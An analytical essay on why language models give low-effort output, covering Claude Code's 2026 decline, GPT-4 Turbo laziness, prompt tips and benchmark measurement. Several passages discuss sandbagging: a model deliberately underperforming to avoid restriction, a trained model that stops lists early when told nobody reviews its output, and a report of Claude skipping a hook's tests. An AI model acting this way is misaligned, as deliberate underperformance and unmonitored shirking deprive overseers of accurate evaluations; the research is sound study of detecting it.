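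Suppose Claude had worked out early in a session that it must not rename a certain function, because another program relied on the name. Its edits would stay in the history, but its reason for keeping the name would be deleted. After an hour's break, Claude could rename the function, or work out the same thing again and again. Users saw Claude forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The constant deletions also changed the cached text, so each request had to process more of it afresh. Anthropic thinks this is why some users' allowances ran out early.

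Anthropic did not catch the bug in human or automated code reviews, in automated tests, or through use by its staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it in most of Anthropic's attempts to reproduce it. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April and later gave the faulty code to its automatic reviewer. When given enough surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the mistake but Opus 4.6 did not.

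During the bug, Claude was working with less information than under the normal harness, and nothing in this case suggests that it had become less inclined to do the work. Its output could still look the same as low effort, because a model that has lost its plan may skip one of its steps.

### The word limit

Opus 4.7 uses more output tokens than its predecessor, and Anthropic says this makes it smarter on hard problems. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April, the day Opus 4.7 came out. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Claude Code also sent the line to the older models.

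An agent uses the text between tool calls to explain what it has found and what it will do next. A 25-word limit leaves room for a sentence or two, so a comparison of three possible causes for a bug would have to happen in the hidden thinking or not at all. Models can often drop some text without harm, as the tests of urgent prompts showed, but GPT-4 failed at counting happy numbers in June 2023 because the text it left out was the working it needed to get the answer.

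Anthropic tested the line for several weeks before the release and saw no decline on the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the line. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

A 3% drop is easy to miss. If an agent passes 70% of tasks, a comparison between two prompts needs about 3,700 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3 points. Running the same tasks with both prompts would reduce that number, but a suite of a few hundred tasks would still often fail to detect the drop. The drop could also be due to chance, because someone who removes many lines and checks many evaluations will find some drops that aren't real, but this is less likely because both models lost the same amount. Anthropic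 did not publish the evaluation, its size or the scores, so the 3% is hard to interpret further.

InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instructions remained in the system prompt after their announced removal. The phrases he cites, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits that Anthropic quoted, so he may have found an older instruction. He also wrote a script that intervened before each edit, and InfoQ treats the improvement he reported as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. This is weak evidence, because it is one user's impression and the script countered five different failures.

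### What the three causes leave unexplained

Willison (2026) read the post-mortem as proof that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the harness had caused them rather than the models. His reading holds for the three causes Anthropic lists. The post-mortem also rules out the theory that users had only grown used to a tool that once seemed magical. Axios had suggested that explanation, as Peter Welinder had for GPT-4 in 2023.

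The post-mortem does not mention adaptive thinking, although Cherny had blamed it for the turns with no reasoning and said his team was investigating it with the model team. Anthropic may have found that the problem was minor or that changing Claude Code could not solve it.

The dates of Anthropic's changes don't match Laurenzo's complaint either. She blames the February updates in the title of her issue, and in Vanik's logs reads per edit fell by nearly half between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic's first change. The second cause overlaps with only the last week of his logs, and the third began after they end. InfoQ finds that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's causes. That is fair for the symptoms, but only the change to the default effort could have produced much of the decline in these data, and most of the decline came before it.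 The new model, adaptive thinking and changes in Vanik's work could all have contributed to the rest.

### The dispute over computing power

Many users thought that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude Code worse to save it. This was plausible because Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and it had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours. It was also limiting its larger Mythos model to selected companies, officially for security reasons. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, though as a competitor OpenAI had an interest in saying so.

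Anthropic told Axios that the effort change had nothing to do with computing constraints or Mythos, and wrote in its post-mortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models". After the post-mortem, it acknowledged in a statement to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*) that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the Claude Code problems had specific technical causes. In May, Orosz (2026, *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*) was still asking whether a lack of capacity explained how Anthropic had treated developers.

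Vanik's report offers only weak evidence of rationing. It concludes that the length of thinking depended on the load on Anthropic's servers, because the estimated length varied by hour of the day after Anthropic hid the thinking, with low points at 5 pm and 7 pm Pacific time. The longest hourly median was 8.8 times the shortest, compared with 2.6 times before. But the longest, at 1 am, is based on 13 blocks, and the next longest, at 6 am, on 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is about 2.6, as it was before. Thinking was also shorter in the evening and at night, taken together, than during working hours, the reverse of what users had suspected.

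The caching bug doesn't look like a deliberate saving, because it made the servers process text that they would otherwise have reused. But by Anthropic's own account, all three changes were meant to use fewer tokens or less time. Medium effort helped users stay within their limits, the caching change was meant to reduce the cost of resuming a session, and the word limit cut output. Anything that saves a subscriber's tokens also saves Anthropic's computing power, so we can't tell from the changes alone whether Anthropic was trying to help users or save computing power. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that latency was "a convenient excuse" for cutting the cost of idle sessions.

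Anthropic's denial is also narrower than it sounds. Its models' weights may well have stayed the same throughout, but it made medium effort the default after its own tests showed slightly worse results at that setting. It judged the time saved to be worth the loss and told users about the change. Its critics have a stronger case that its later replies were slow and not open enough than that it secretly degraded the product.

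Outside measurements give little indication of how large the decline was. Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5, both older models. These similar rates show no decline. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Without the underlying counts or the tasks, nobody can tell how much of that drop came from Claude Code.

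### What outsiders can check

Users can verify more of this episode than ChatGPT users could in 2023, because Claude Code runs on their own computers. It logs each session, and users can record its traffic with Anthropic's servers through a proxy. Vanik did this to confirm that the responses no longer contained any thinking text. The same method could reveal the three things Anthropic changed: the effort level in each request, the instruction to delete old reasoning, and the wording of the system prompt.

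The release notes record the effort default by date, and they show the gap between 7 and 22 April. But no changelog entry between 25 March and 18 April names the other two causes, the caching change and the word limit, or the caching fix, so a user who relied on the changelog would have found no explanation for Claude's forgetfulness. Entries from that period do show that idle sessions were a concern. On 26 March, for example, Anthropic added a prompt that encourages returning users to clear old conversations.

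Anthropic's claim that its API was unaffected can be partly tested. Developers who call the API choose their own effort level and write their own system prompt, so none of the three changes would have affected them. But according to the changelog, the default had also been medium for people who used Claude Code with an API key. Sending the API the same tasks at the same effort level every week from February to April could have shown whether the model itself had changed, but no such series of tests seems to exist for Claude Code's tasks.

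Outsiders can't see how adaptive thinking leads a model to skip its reasoning, or read Anthropic's internal evaluations. Vanik asks in the report for a count of thinking tokens in each response, which would let users monitor the amount of reasoning even when they can't read it. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, asked Claude whether Anthropic had weakened it. Claude answered that the configuration changes were real but that claims of "secret nerfing" went too far. That is close to what the evidence supports, but Claude has no access to its own settings history and could only have been summarizing what people had written online.

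## What caused low effort in these cases, and whether any of it was strategic

People changed different things in these cases and measured the results in different ways. The table puts the main ones side by side.

| Case | What changed | Measure | Size of the effect | Repeated? | Cause known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo complaints, 2023 | Model version, perhaps also ChatGPT's system prompt | Users' reports | No figure | Many similar reports | No |
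| Aider's refactoring tasks | Edit format | Pass rate; tasks with placeholders | 20% to 61%; 12 to 4 | Same direction on three other GPT-4 versions | Partly |
| The same tasks | Added tip and three pleas | Pass rate | Fell in both formats | No | No |
| Lynch's date test | May or December in the system prompt | Length | 5% shorter for December | One attempt found no difference | No |
| Vogel's tips | Offer of $200 | Length | 11% longer | Larger tests found little change in accuracy | No |
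| EmotionPrompt | Added emotional sentence | Score on BIG-Bench | 4% for the average sentence, with prompts written by people | A later test found 1%, not significant | No |
| Urgent wording | "I'm in a big hurry" | Length; accuracy | 5 to 11% shorter; accuracy about the same | Not known | Probably the request for a quick answer |
| Ma and Liu | Instruction to be exhaustive | Length | Up to 5 times as long | Longer in four of five cases | Probably the instruction |
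| LIFEBench, o3-mini | "At least" instead of "equal to" 8,192 words | Score for length | 16.7 to 76.2 | Not known | Partly (refusals) |
| LongWriter | Longest training answers, 1,000 or 2,000 words | Longest output | 900 to 1,800 words | Later work partly agrees | Yes, for one open model |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Blocked stop marker and added structure | Length | 445 to 15,651 words | Not known | Yes, early stopping |
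| Claude Code, 2026 | Default effort, a caching bug, a word limit | Anthropic's evaluations | "Slightly" lower for effort; 3% for the word limit | The word limit hurt two models | Yes, Anthropic confirmed all three |

### Which changes mattered most

Changing the format or the instructions affected results far more than promises and pleas did. A new edit format tripled GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate, and an instruction to be exhaustive tripled the length of GPT-4o's essay. A promise of payment raised average accuracy across 23 models by half a point. Raising GPT-5's effort setting from low to high had an effect in between, adding about 7 points on Aider's main benchmark.

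This comparison puts tips at a partial disadvantage because researchers mostly tested them on short answers, which leave little to omit. Two experiments avoid the problem by testing both kinds of change on the same tasks. On Aider's 89 refactoring tasks, the new format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points, while the tip and pleas lowered it. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, judges usually preferred entries written after a direct appeal to perform well, but promising an outcome the model favored made almost no difference. The direct appeal is a kind of plea, so pleas may help long pieces of writing more than the accuracy tests suggest.

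Output format doesn't always matter as much as it did for GPT-4 Turbo. Willison (2024) summarizes a test in which four models returned code either in Markdown, the simple markup that chat windows use, or wrapped in JSON. All four passed more tasks with Markdown, but the gain ranged from 0.4 points for one version of GPT-4o to 9.5 for DeepSeek's coding model. The test measured whether the code was correct, so it is weak evidence about whether format leads models to omit work.

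Some measures also miss omissions. Ma and Liu scored how many of the expected topics an answer covered, mainly by looking for keywords. GPT-4o's list of alignment challenges scored 0.90 out of 1, although it had five items and the prompt asked for at least eight.

### Causes in training

The length of training answers is the best-established cause of this kind. When Bai and colleagues changed that length and little else, the longest output of one open model changed too. The same cause is plausible for other chat models of 2024, but their developers have not published the data that would confirm it.

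The evidence suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's low effort came from the model itself, but it doesn't show what in the model's training was responsible. Gauthier gave three versions the same tasks in the same edit format. On his leaderboard, the November version completed about half of the tasks, and the January and April versions completed about a third. Aider (2024) describes the April version as much more prone to lazy coding than the earlier previews. OpenAI also tried to fix the problem by releasing a new model, but *OpenAI Embeddings* (2024) noted that the company described the improvements only vaguely.

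In December 2023, The Decoder reported a hypothesis that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo further to cut costs, meaning that it trained a cheaper model to imitate a larger one. The cheaper model would then have lost solutions that the original had memorized. That could explain why GPT-4 Turbo solved fewer coding problems, and often only on the second try. It doesn't explain why a model would leave a placeholder in a task that amounts to cutting and pasting, because that requires no memorized solution.

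Two other proposals remain guesses. Ma and Liu's idea that raters taught models to be brief is untested, and the LIFEBench results count against it. The winter break hypothesis also places the cause in training data, but nobody has shown that a December effect exists. According to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*, some users noticed ChatGPT refusing to complete tasks after Thanksgiving (23 November in 2023).

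### Causes in the product

Anthropic is the only developer to have confirmed causes, and all three were in Claude Code rather than in the model's weights. It explains how these causes worked better than it establishes how large their effects were. Anthropic knows which effort level Claude Code sent, and it gives as a general rule that longer thinking produces better output. It explains how the caching bug made Claude lose its earlier reasoning but doesn't measure the damage. For the word limit, it removed the line from the prompt and compared scores, but it also writes that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the line may not account for the whole loss.

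The three changes affected different groups of users on different dates. Anthropic writes that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which it found hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Three separate software edits were enough to make the quality of work vary from day to day in a way that could be mistaken for unwillingness.

Adaptive thinking is a probable fourth cause. Laurenzo's issue claimed that Claude's thinking had already dropped by about 67% by late February. In reply, bcherny, the lead developer of Claude Code, named two changes that "would have impacted this": adaptive thinking on 9 February and the medium effort default, which he dated to 3 March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the February drop. He therefore accepted that a change to Claude Code had reduced the amount of reasoning, but Anthropic has not confirmed that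 this made the work worse.

A changed system prompt or a wish to save money may have caused ChatGPT's low effort in 2023, but neither is confirmed. Matsakis cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT cost OpenAI nearly $700,000 a day even before GPT-4, and pointed out that shorter answers would reduce the bill. Cost-cutting by a developer would be a non-strategic cause, because "strategic" in the definition of sandbagging refers to the model's purpose, not the developer's.

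### Causes in the request

Experiments on prompts are more informative than complaints because the researcher knows what changed. If only the edit format differs between two large sets of answers, the format caused the difference, even if nobody has settled why, as with Aider's diffs. Ma and Liu's evidence is weaker because they changed the temperature along with the instruction. In LIFEBench, nobody knows why the words "equal to" led o3-mini to refuse so many requests for very long texts.

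Ma and Liu's other two experiments bear on two more possible causes of short answers. One is that the model loses track of the request. They gave models 12 facts to remember and then sent up to 200 messages, each with 400 to 800 words of irrelevant text, and the models remembered the facts far better than expected. The other is that decoding, the process that picks each token, misses a better answer that the model rates as more probable. They compared the probability of a model's own answer to a puzzle about two trains with that of a correct solution, and found little sign of this. Neither result suggests that forgetting or decoding caused the short answers, though one puzzle is weak evidence and recalling 12 facts is easier than writing 1,000 words.

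### Two predictions about effort

A model that held back on purpose would need something to gain or avoid, so its effort should depend on what the prompt indicates would follow from a high score. One model's effort did depend on this when researchers told it that a high score in mathematics would keep it from being deployed. If low effort is only a habit, it should depend on task length, output format and settings, regardless of the stakes.

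The tests in the table weren't designed to decide between these predictions, though their results can still fit some predictions better than others. Few tests varied both the stakes and the format. Almost all the tests that varied the stakes gave the model a reason to do well, but sandbagging requires a reason to do badly.

The GPT-4 Turbo cases are consistent with a habit. Wensing got his full list of weeks by supplying an example of the format, which did not change what the model would gain by answering, and Matsakis reported that rephrasing a request sometimes worked. In Aider's tests, placeholders were rare in short exercises and more common in long refactoring tasks, but became less common when the edit format changed. It is hard to see what a model would gain by leaving out code in one format and writing it in another.

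Lynch's date test provides little evidence about the effect of stakes, because a date carries no reward or penalty. The most natural explanation for a real December effect would be that the model was imitating human writing. According to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*, Arawjo also thought the difference was too small for users to notice.

Tips and threats come closest to varying the stakes, and effort did not rise consistently with the stakes. If a model worked for money, a larger tip should help at least as much as a smaller one, but the largest Llama 2 model became less accurate with every increase. The blogger minimaxir (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for stories of exactly 200 characters and threatened it with death, both in ordinary type and in capitals. The threat in capitals worked much better, although the consequence was the same.

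The effects of promised rewards were just as erratic. Telling the model it would make its mother proud worked badly for the 200-character stories, and so did threatening it with the loss of its job. But in the blogger's test of news articles, combining the two produced the highest-scoring article. Chance and sensitivity to wording would produce inconsistent results like these.

These results are stronger evidence against the folk remedy than against sandbagging, because a language model has no obvious use for $200. Zhou and Ackerman partly addressed this objection by offering outcomes that each model had ranked highly, and found no gain. The Wharton team's emailed threat to shut the model down clearly lowered scores only for Google's models, which replied to the email instead of the question.

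One result fits the strategic prediction. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, judges liked entries less when the sponsor would fund something harmful, so the quality of the work depended on what winning would fund. But training a model to avoid helping harmful causes could produce this without any planning by the model, and the ordinary requests that led to complaints carried no such prize.

When asked for long answers, some models gave false reasons for writing less. The excuse probably comes from training text rather than an attempt to hide low effort, because base models sometimes made it too. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 35 times as much when He and colleagues blocked its stop marker and steered it through the sections, without changing the stakes.

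The default effort level in Claude Code fell for users regardless of what they were working on. In the five sessions Cherny examined, Claude's failures came on turns without reasoning, and nothing suggests that the stakes were different on those turns.

### What a model's own account is worth

One reason for caution is that a model that leaves half of a benchmark unfinished out of habit may write the same answers, and get the same score, as one that does so on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* identifies this as a practical gap, because most methods for detecting sandbagging try to recover a hidden ability rather than identify underperformance from the answers themselves.

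Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built a model that shows how hard it is to tell strategic low effort from other low effort. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to stop early on lists of 8 to 14 simple items, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody reviews its answers. In one training example, the user asks the model to sort ten customer messages into categories. The answer covers all ten when the system prompt includes "All outputs are audited for task completion before delivery", but stops after six, without comment, when that sentence is replaced with "Outputs reach the user unfiltered".

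They also trained the model to finish its lists when the system prompt was generic or missing, so a tester using ordinary prompts would probably see complete lists. They trained a control model to finish its lists whatever the prompt indicated about review.

Kane and colleagues then tried to get both the lazy model and the control to reveal the habit. They used ten probes and collected 100 answers to each from each model. Five of the probes ask a question and supply the start of a confession. For example, one asks why the model sometimes stops partway through a list, and begins the reply with "Honestly, the real reason I truncate multi-item tasks is". The other five are openings of documents about an AI system, such as a bug report about unfinished lists, which the model has to continue. Another language model judged whether each answer revealed the habit. The rates for the two models were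 indistinguishable.

The control did not have the habit, so its confessions were false. A confession from the lazy model would not be evidence that it stops early, or of why it does. The judge's rules made false confessions likely, because the judge counted any plausible explanation for the pattern as revealing the habit, and a model that continues the sentence about "the real reason" can hardly avoid giving one. The test does not show whether the lazy model could describe its habit in answer to a neutral question.

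Explanations that users get from deployed models have the same weakness. *Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks*, a user's post on Hacker News, describes a stop hook that told Claude to run tests before finishing. According to the post, Claude skipped the tests and, when challenged, wrote that it had been prioritizing "wrapping up" over the hook's instructions and would follow them from then on. A few turns later it ignored the hook again. Claude's explanation, taken literally, is an admission that it wanted to finish early. But Claude gave it after the user complained, and it did not predict what Claude did next.

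Counting words is no more reliable. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) reports that Claude's use of the word "simplest" rose by 642% in the logs behind Laurenzo's complaint. A model inclined to do less work might use the word more, but so might one working on different tasks or following a system prompt that recommended simple solutions.

In the mathematics experiment, the model wrote in its reasoning before answering that it needed to underperform, which is good evidence of strategy. Reasoning that contains no such plan is only weak evidence against strategy, because models can leave out what influenced their answers. A commenter in the thread started by bcherny quoted Anthropic research on questions that contained hints. Among answers in which the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

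Kane and colleagues' own method measures how quickly a model shows laziness during fine-tuning, so it doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. They fine-tuned each model on 450 examples of open laziness, updating only a small, random share of its parameters. A model that already has the habit should then show it sooner than one that doesn't. The lazy model did, and the gap with the control was widest when they updated 10 to 50% of the parameters.

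When Kane and colleagues compared their five trained models, however, all five struggled to learn laziness, including the one that already had it. They suspect the list format was the reason, because the other habits they tested appeared in ordinary prose. The method also needs access to the model's weights and examples of the suspected habit, and they haven't established how often it gives false alarms or misses.

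Even a reliable detector would not establish a model's motive. The lazy model's effort depends on oversight, as a strategic model's might, but it learned this from paired examples in which one clause appeared with short lists, so it may have no aim. Sensitivity to stakes would therefore be a reason to investigate a model further, but would not by itself establish sandbagging.

### When a setting is explanation enough

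None of this makes a hidden motive likely in the documented cases. When a setting already explains a result, assuming a motive adds nothing to the explanation. For example, if a lower effort level makes Claude think less, we would expect the same results whether or not Claude also wanted to think less.

This argument is strongest when removing a suspected cause also removes the behavior, as when He and colleagues blocked the stop marker. It is slightly weaker for Claude Code, because Anthropic reversed all three changes but gave a figure for the effect of only one, the word limit. For GPT-4 Turbo, nobody has identified the cause, so the argument relies on how strongly the omissions depended on format and length.

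Strategic low effort is harder to rule out with adaptive thinking than with deleted reasoning or a word limit, which the software imposes. Adaptive thinking is also a setting, but under it the model "decides how long to think for", as Cherny put it. A model with a reason to do less could choose to think less, and its logs might look just like Vanik's. The five transcripts still give no hint of such a reason, because the details that Claude invented in them would bring it no evident benefit.

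A more direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could give a model Aider's 89 refactoring tasks with system prompts that differ in a single clause, as Kane and colleagues' training prompts do. They could tell the model in one version that developers will restrict it if it scores well, and in another that the score has no consequences. A third version would contain an irrelevant clause of the same length, to measure the effect of wording alone. Researchers could then run each version in two edit formats and count the missing code to see whether the omissions depend on the stakes or the format.

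## What one benchmark run says about capability

In April 2026, a benchmark result appeared to support users' ongoing complaints about Claude Code. BridgeMind, the team behind the coding benchmark BridgeBench, wrote on X that Claude Opus 4.6 was "NERFED", slang for weakened. A week earlier, the model had ranked second on BridgeBench's hallucination test with a score of 83.3%. On a retest, it ranked tenth with 68.3%.

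Okoth (2026) reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* that computer scientist Paul Calcraft called the post's claim "incredibly bad science". The first run had 6 tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks they shared, Opus 4.6 scored 87.6% in the first run and 85.4% in the second, and most of that small drop came from a single made-up answer.

A benchmark score estimates how often a model would succeed on tasks of that kind. Its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error is at most:

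√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is about 15 points for a score of 83.3% on 6 tasks and about 8 points for 68.3% on 30 tasks. The standard error of the difference is about 17 points, which is more than the 15-point drop between the two scores. These standard errors are upper limits, because scores vary less when tasks give partial credit.

The extra tasks probably explain much of the drop. Calcraft reports 87.6% for the first run and BridgeMind reports 83.3%, so the two figures may use different measures. If the figures are close enough to combine, Opus 4.6 scored about 64% on the 24 new tasks, which suggests that those tasks were harder than the original six.

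The retest was therefore not evidence for or against a decline. Six tasks, each run once, can't reveal a modest drop, and Anthropic's own tests missed a 3% drop caused by its word limit. Okoth doesn't give the effort setting for either run, and that setting could matter as much as the number of tasks.

### Random and systematic error

Random error comes from luck in the sampling of answers and the selection of tasks, and it can push a score up or down. More tasks and more attempts reduce it, but not equally. With n tasks and k attempts at each:

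standard error = √((B + W/k)/n)

B is the variance of the model's success rate from task to task, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. If a model always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half, W is zero and repeated attempts don't reduce the standard error. If it has a 50% chance on every task, B is zero and making four attempts at each task instead of one halves the standard error. When two runs use the same tasks, B mostly cancels out of the comparison, so Calcraft's six shared tasks are more informative than the two full scores.

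Systematic error comes from the configuration, pushes every run in the same direction, and can be large. In Aider's refactoring test, GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the 89 tasks with search/replace blocks and 61% with unified diffs. The standard errors are about 4 and 5 points, so the gap is about six standard errors of the difference. Running the search/replace configuration a hundred times would have given a precise estimate of about 20%, but would not have shown that the same model could score three times as much.

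In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a program searched for prompts that would help a language model judge AI-written clinical notes. It tested every candidate with reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. With those settings, the chosen prompt scored 0.546 on 151 pairs held out of the search. The same prompt scored 0.669 at high effort with a limit of 12,000 tokens (95% interval for the gain, 0.059 to 0.189). The researchers changed the effort and the limit together, so either could have caused the gain. Either way, the search may have rejected good prompts because the model had no room to carry them out.

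The harness can matter as much as the prompt. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. A score may also come from more than one model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes test runs of Claude Fable 5 in which the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Anthropic's safety filters flagged.

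### How the scoring rule changes the result

An evaluator who repeats each question also has to decide how to combine the attempts. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (March 2025), Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt and scored the answers under three rules. The strictest counted a question as correct only if all 100 answers were right, the middle rule allowed about as many errors as a person might make, and the most lenient required 51 right answers.

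The models did better than random guessing under the lenient rule, but with most prompts they barely did under the strictest rule. The answers were the same in both cases, so one reader could conclude that GPT-4o has some graduate-level knowledge of science and another that it has none.

Comparing the models with guessing understates their ability, though. A guesser has a 25% chance of answering a four-option question correctly, but almost no chance of doing so 100 times in a row. Under the strictest rule, a guesser would score close to zero, so a model that scores 25% reliably answers about a quarter of the questions correctly.

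Meincke and colleagues also found that replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 points in either direction. With 100 attempts per prompt, the standard deviation of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance can't explain the largest changes. These changes balanced out across all 198 questions. A failure on one question under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-4o can answer it. The average is much more stable, although removing the instruction about how to format the answer did lower it.

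The right scoring rule depends on how the answers will be used. Suppose a model writes a working program in 30% of its attempts. A programmer with good tests can let it try ten times and will get a working program 97% of the time. Someone who can't check the program needs the first attempt to work, so 30% is the relevant figure.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes less sense for multiple-choice questions, because on a question with four options, four random guesses include the right answer 68% of the time.

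### What changes with the effort setting

Effort settings are easy to vary, and several papers from 2026 did so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied a related setting, the number of tokens an agent may use. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI argues that a curve describes a model's capability better than a single score, because the score rises with the token budget. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound on capability.

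A fixed token budget mainly hurts performance on long tasks, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a separate set of short hacking exercises, one recent model could handle tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 4 hours with 50 million.

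Scores eventually level off as the token budget grows. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns and a plateau for models from every release period it examined. AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. It suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. An evaluator who finds a plateau has better grounds for treating the score as the model's limit, at least with that harness.

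*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at different effort settings with the same tasks and prompts. The tasks came from competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects). Higher effort often raised the total score, but models also failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five new tasks at extra-high effort but failed eight it had solved at high effort, so its score fell from 76 to 73 of 89 tasks.

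Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. In a check with four runs on another benchmark, reversals, where a model solves a task at one effort setting but fails it at a higher one, occurred about as often as expected by chance. The results therefore show that a single run at the top setting will miss tasks the model can do, but not that extra effort makes any given task harder. The reversals on GPQA are less informative because a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, and a model that was guessing would often solve a question at one setting and miss it at the next.

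The name of an effort setting isn't a reliable guide to how much work the model does. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, agents reread their whole history at every step, so a model that thinks less per step but takes more steps can cost more. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 steps at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, which cost 4.6 times as much.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check shows the first attempt failed. This strategy matched or beat always using the highest effort for every model and benchmark, and raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6%. But we would expect more successes because the model gets two chances at each hard task. Combining runs at different settings helps measure capability because it shows more of what a model can do, but a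 fair comparison between models has to give each the same number of attempts.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 reports of bugs that were already fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, and the differences among its four effort settings were not significant. The wording of the prompt had a far larger effect. The rate was 36.5% when the prompt told the agent to edit the code and 88.5% when it told the agent to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if there was nothing to fix.

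The effect of effort was small. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gloaguen and colleagues report 60.5% for what seems to be the same model, prompt and extra-high effort setting that produced 65.8%. Those two results differ by about as much as the results for the lowest and highest effort settings.

High effort can also take more time than a task allows. Yu (2026), in *LOLPlay*, had three models play 36 short challenges in the video game League of Legends, which keeps running while a model thinks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine challenges at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. At high effort it took about 17 seconds per response instead of 7 and made 27 moves per challenge instead of 44. No model did better at high effort than at low.

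The counts are small, with 16 successes at low effort and 10 at high across all three models, so chance could explain the difference. Delay doesn't explain every case, since GPT-6.1 Sol responded slightly faster at high effort than at medium. But an evaluator who assumed that the highest setting brings out the most ability might have underestimated Astra.

### What a success and a failure show

Capability means performance under the best conditions found, so a clean run gives a lower bound on it, apart from random error. GPT-4 Turbo scored 61% on 89 refactoring tasks, with a 95% interval of about 51 to 71%, so it could complete at least half of such tasks. Its 20% score with search/replace blocks doesn't show that it couldn't do the tasks it failed, and it completed many of them in the later 61% run.

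*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues more generally that without a description of the elicitation, a claim about capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". That is true of claims that a model can't do something, but too strong for claims that it can. If a model proves a theorem, it can prove that theorem, and leaving out the system prompt only makes the result hard to repeat.

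AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview shows why failure has to be interpreted carefully. The model couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI wrote that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before them. The model's performance on AISI's simulated attacks was also still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

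A failure becomes evidence of inability once an evaluator has tried to remove its other causes. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote guidelines for deciding which failures to attribute to the model. It calls a failure "spurious" if a small amount of training, a better harness or a bug fix would remove it across nearly all tasks. Its examples include "laziness", which it defines as doing part of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it, or describing the work instead of doing it. Placeholder code fits this definition.

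METR contrasts spurious failures with "real" ones, which have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. It also describes failures whose fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. To recognize a spurious failure caused by the model's habits, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and whether the model keeps erring in the same direction. METR says these guidelines are informed guesses that it has not tested experimentally.

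Better elicitation doesn't always reveal more ability. METR (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, beat its usual general-purpose harnesses on long software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with Claude Code as with ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 probably did no better with Codex than with Triframe, a more elaborate harness that generates and rates several possible actions before each step, although the difference was not statistically significant.

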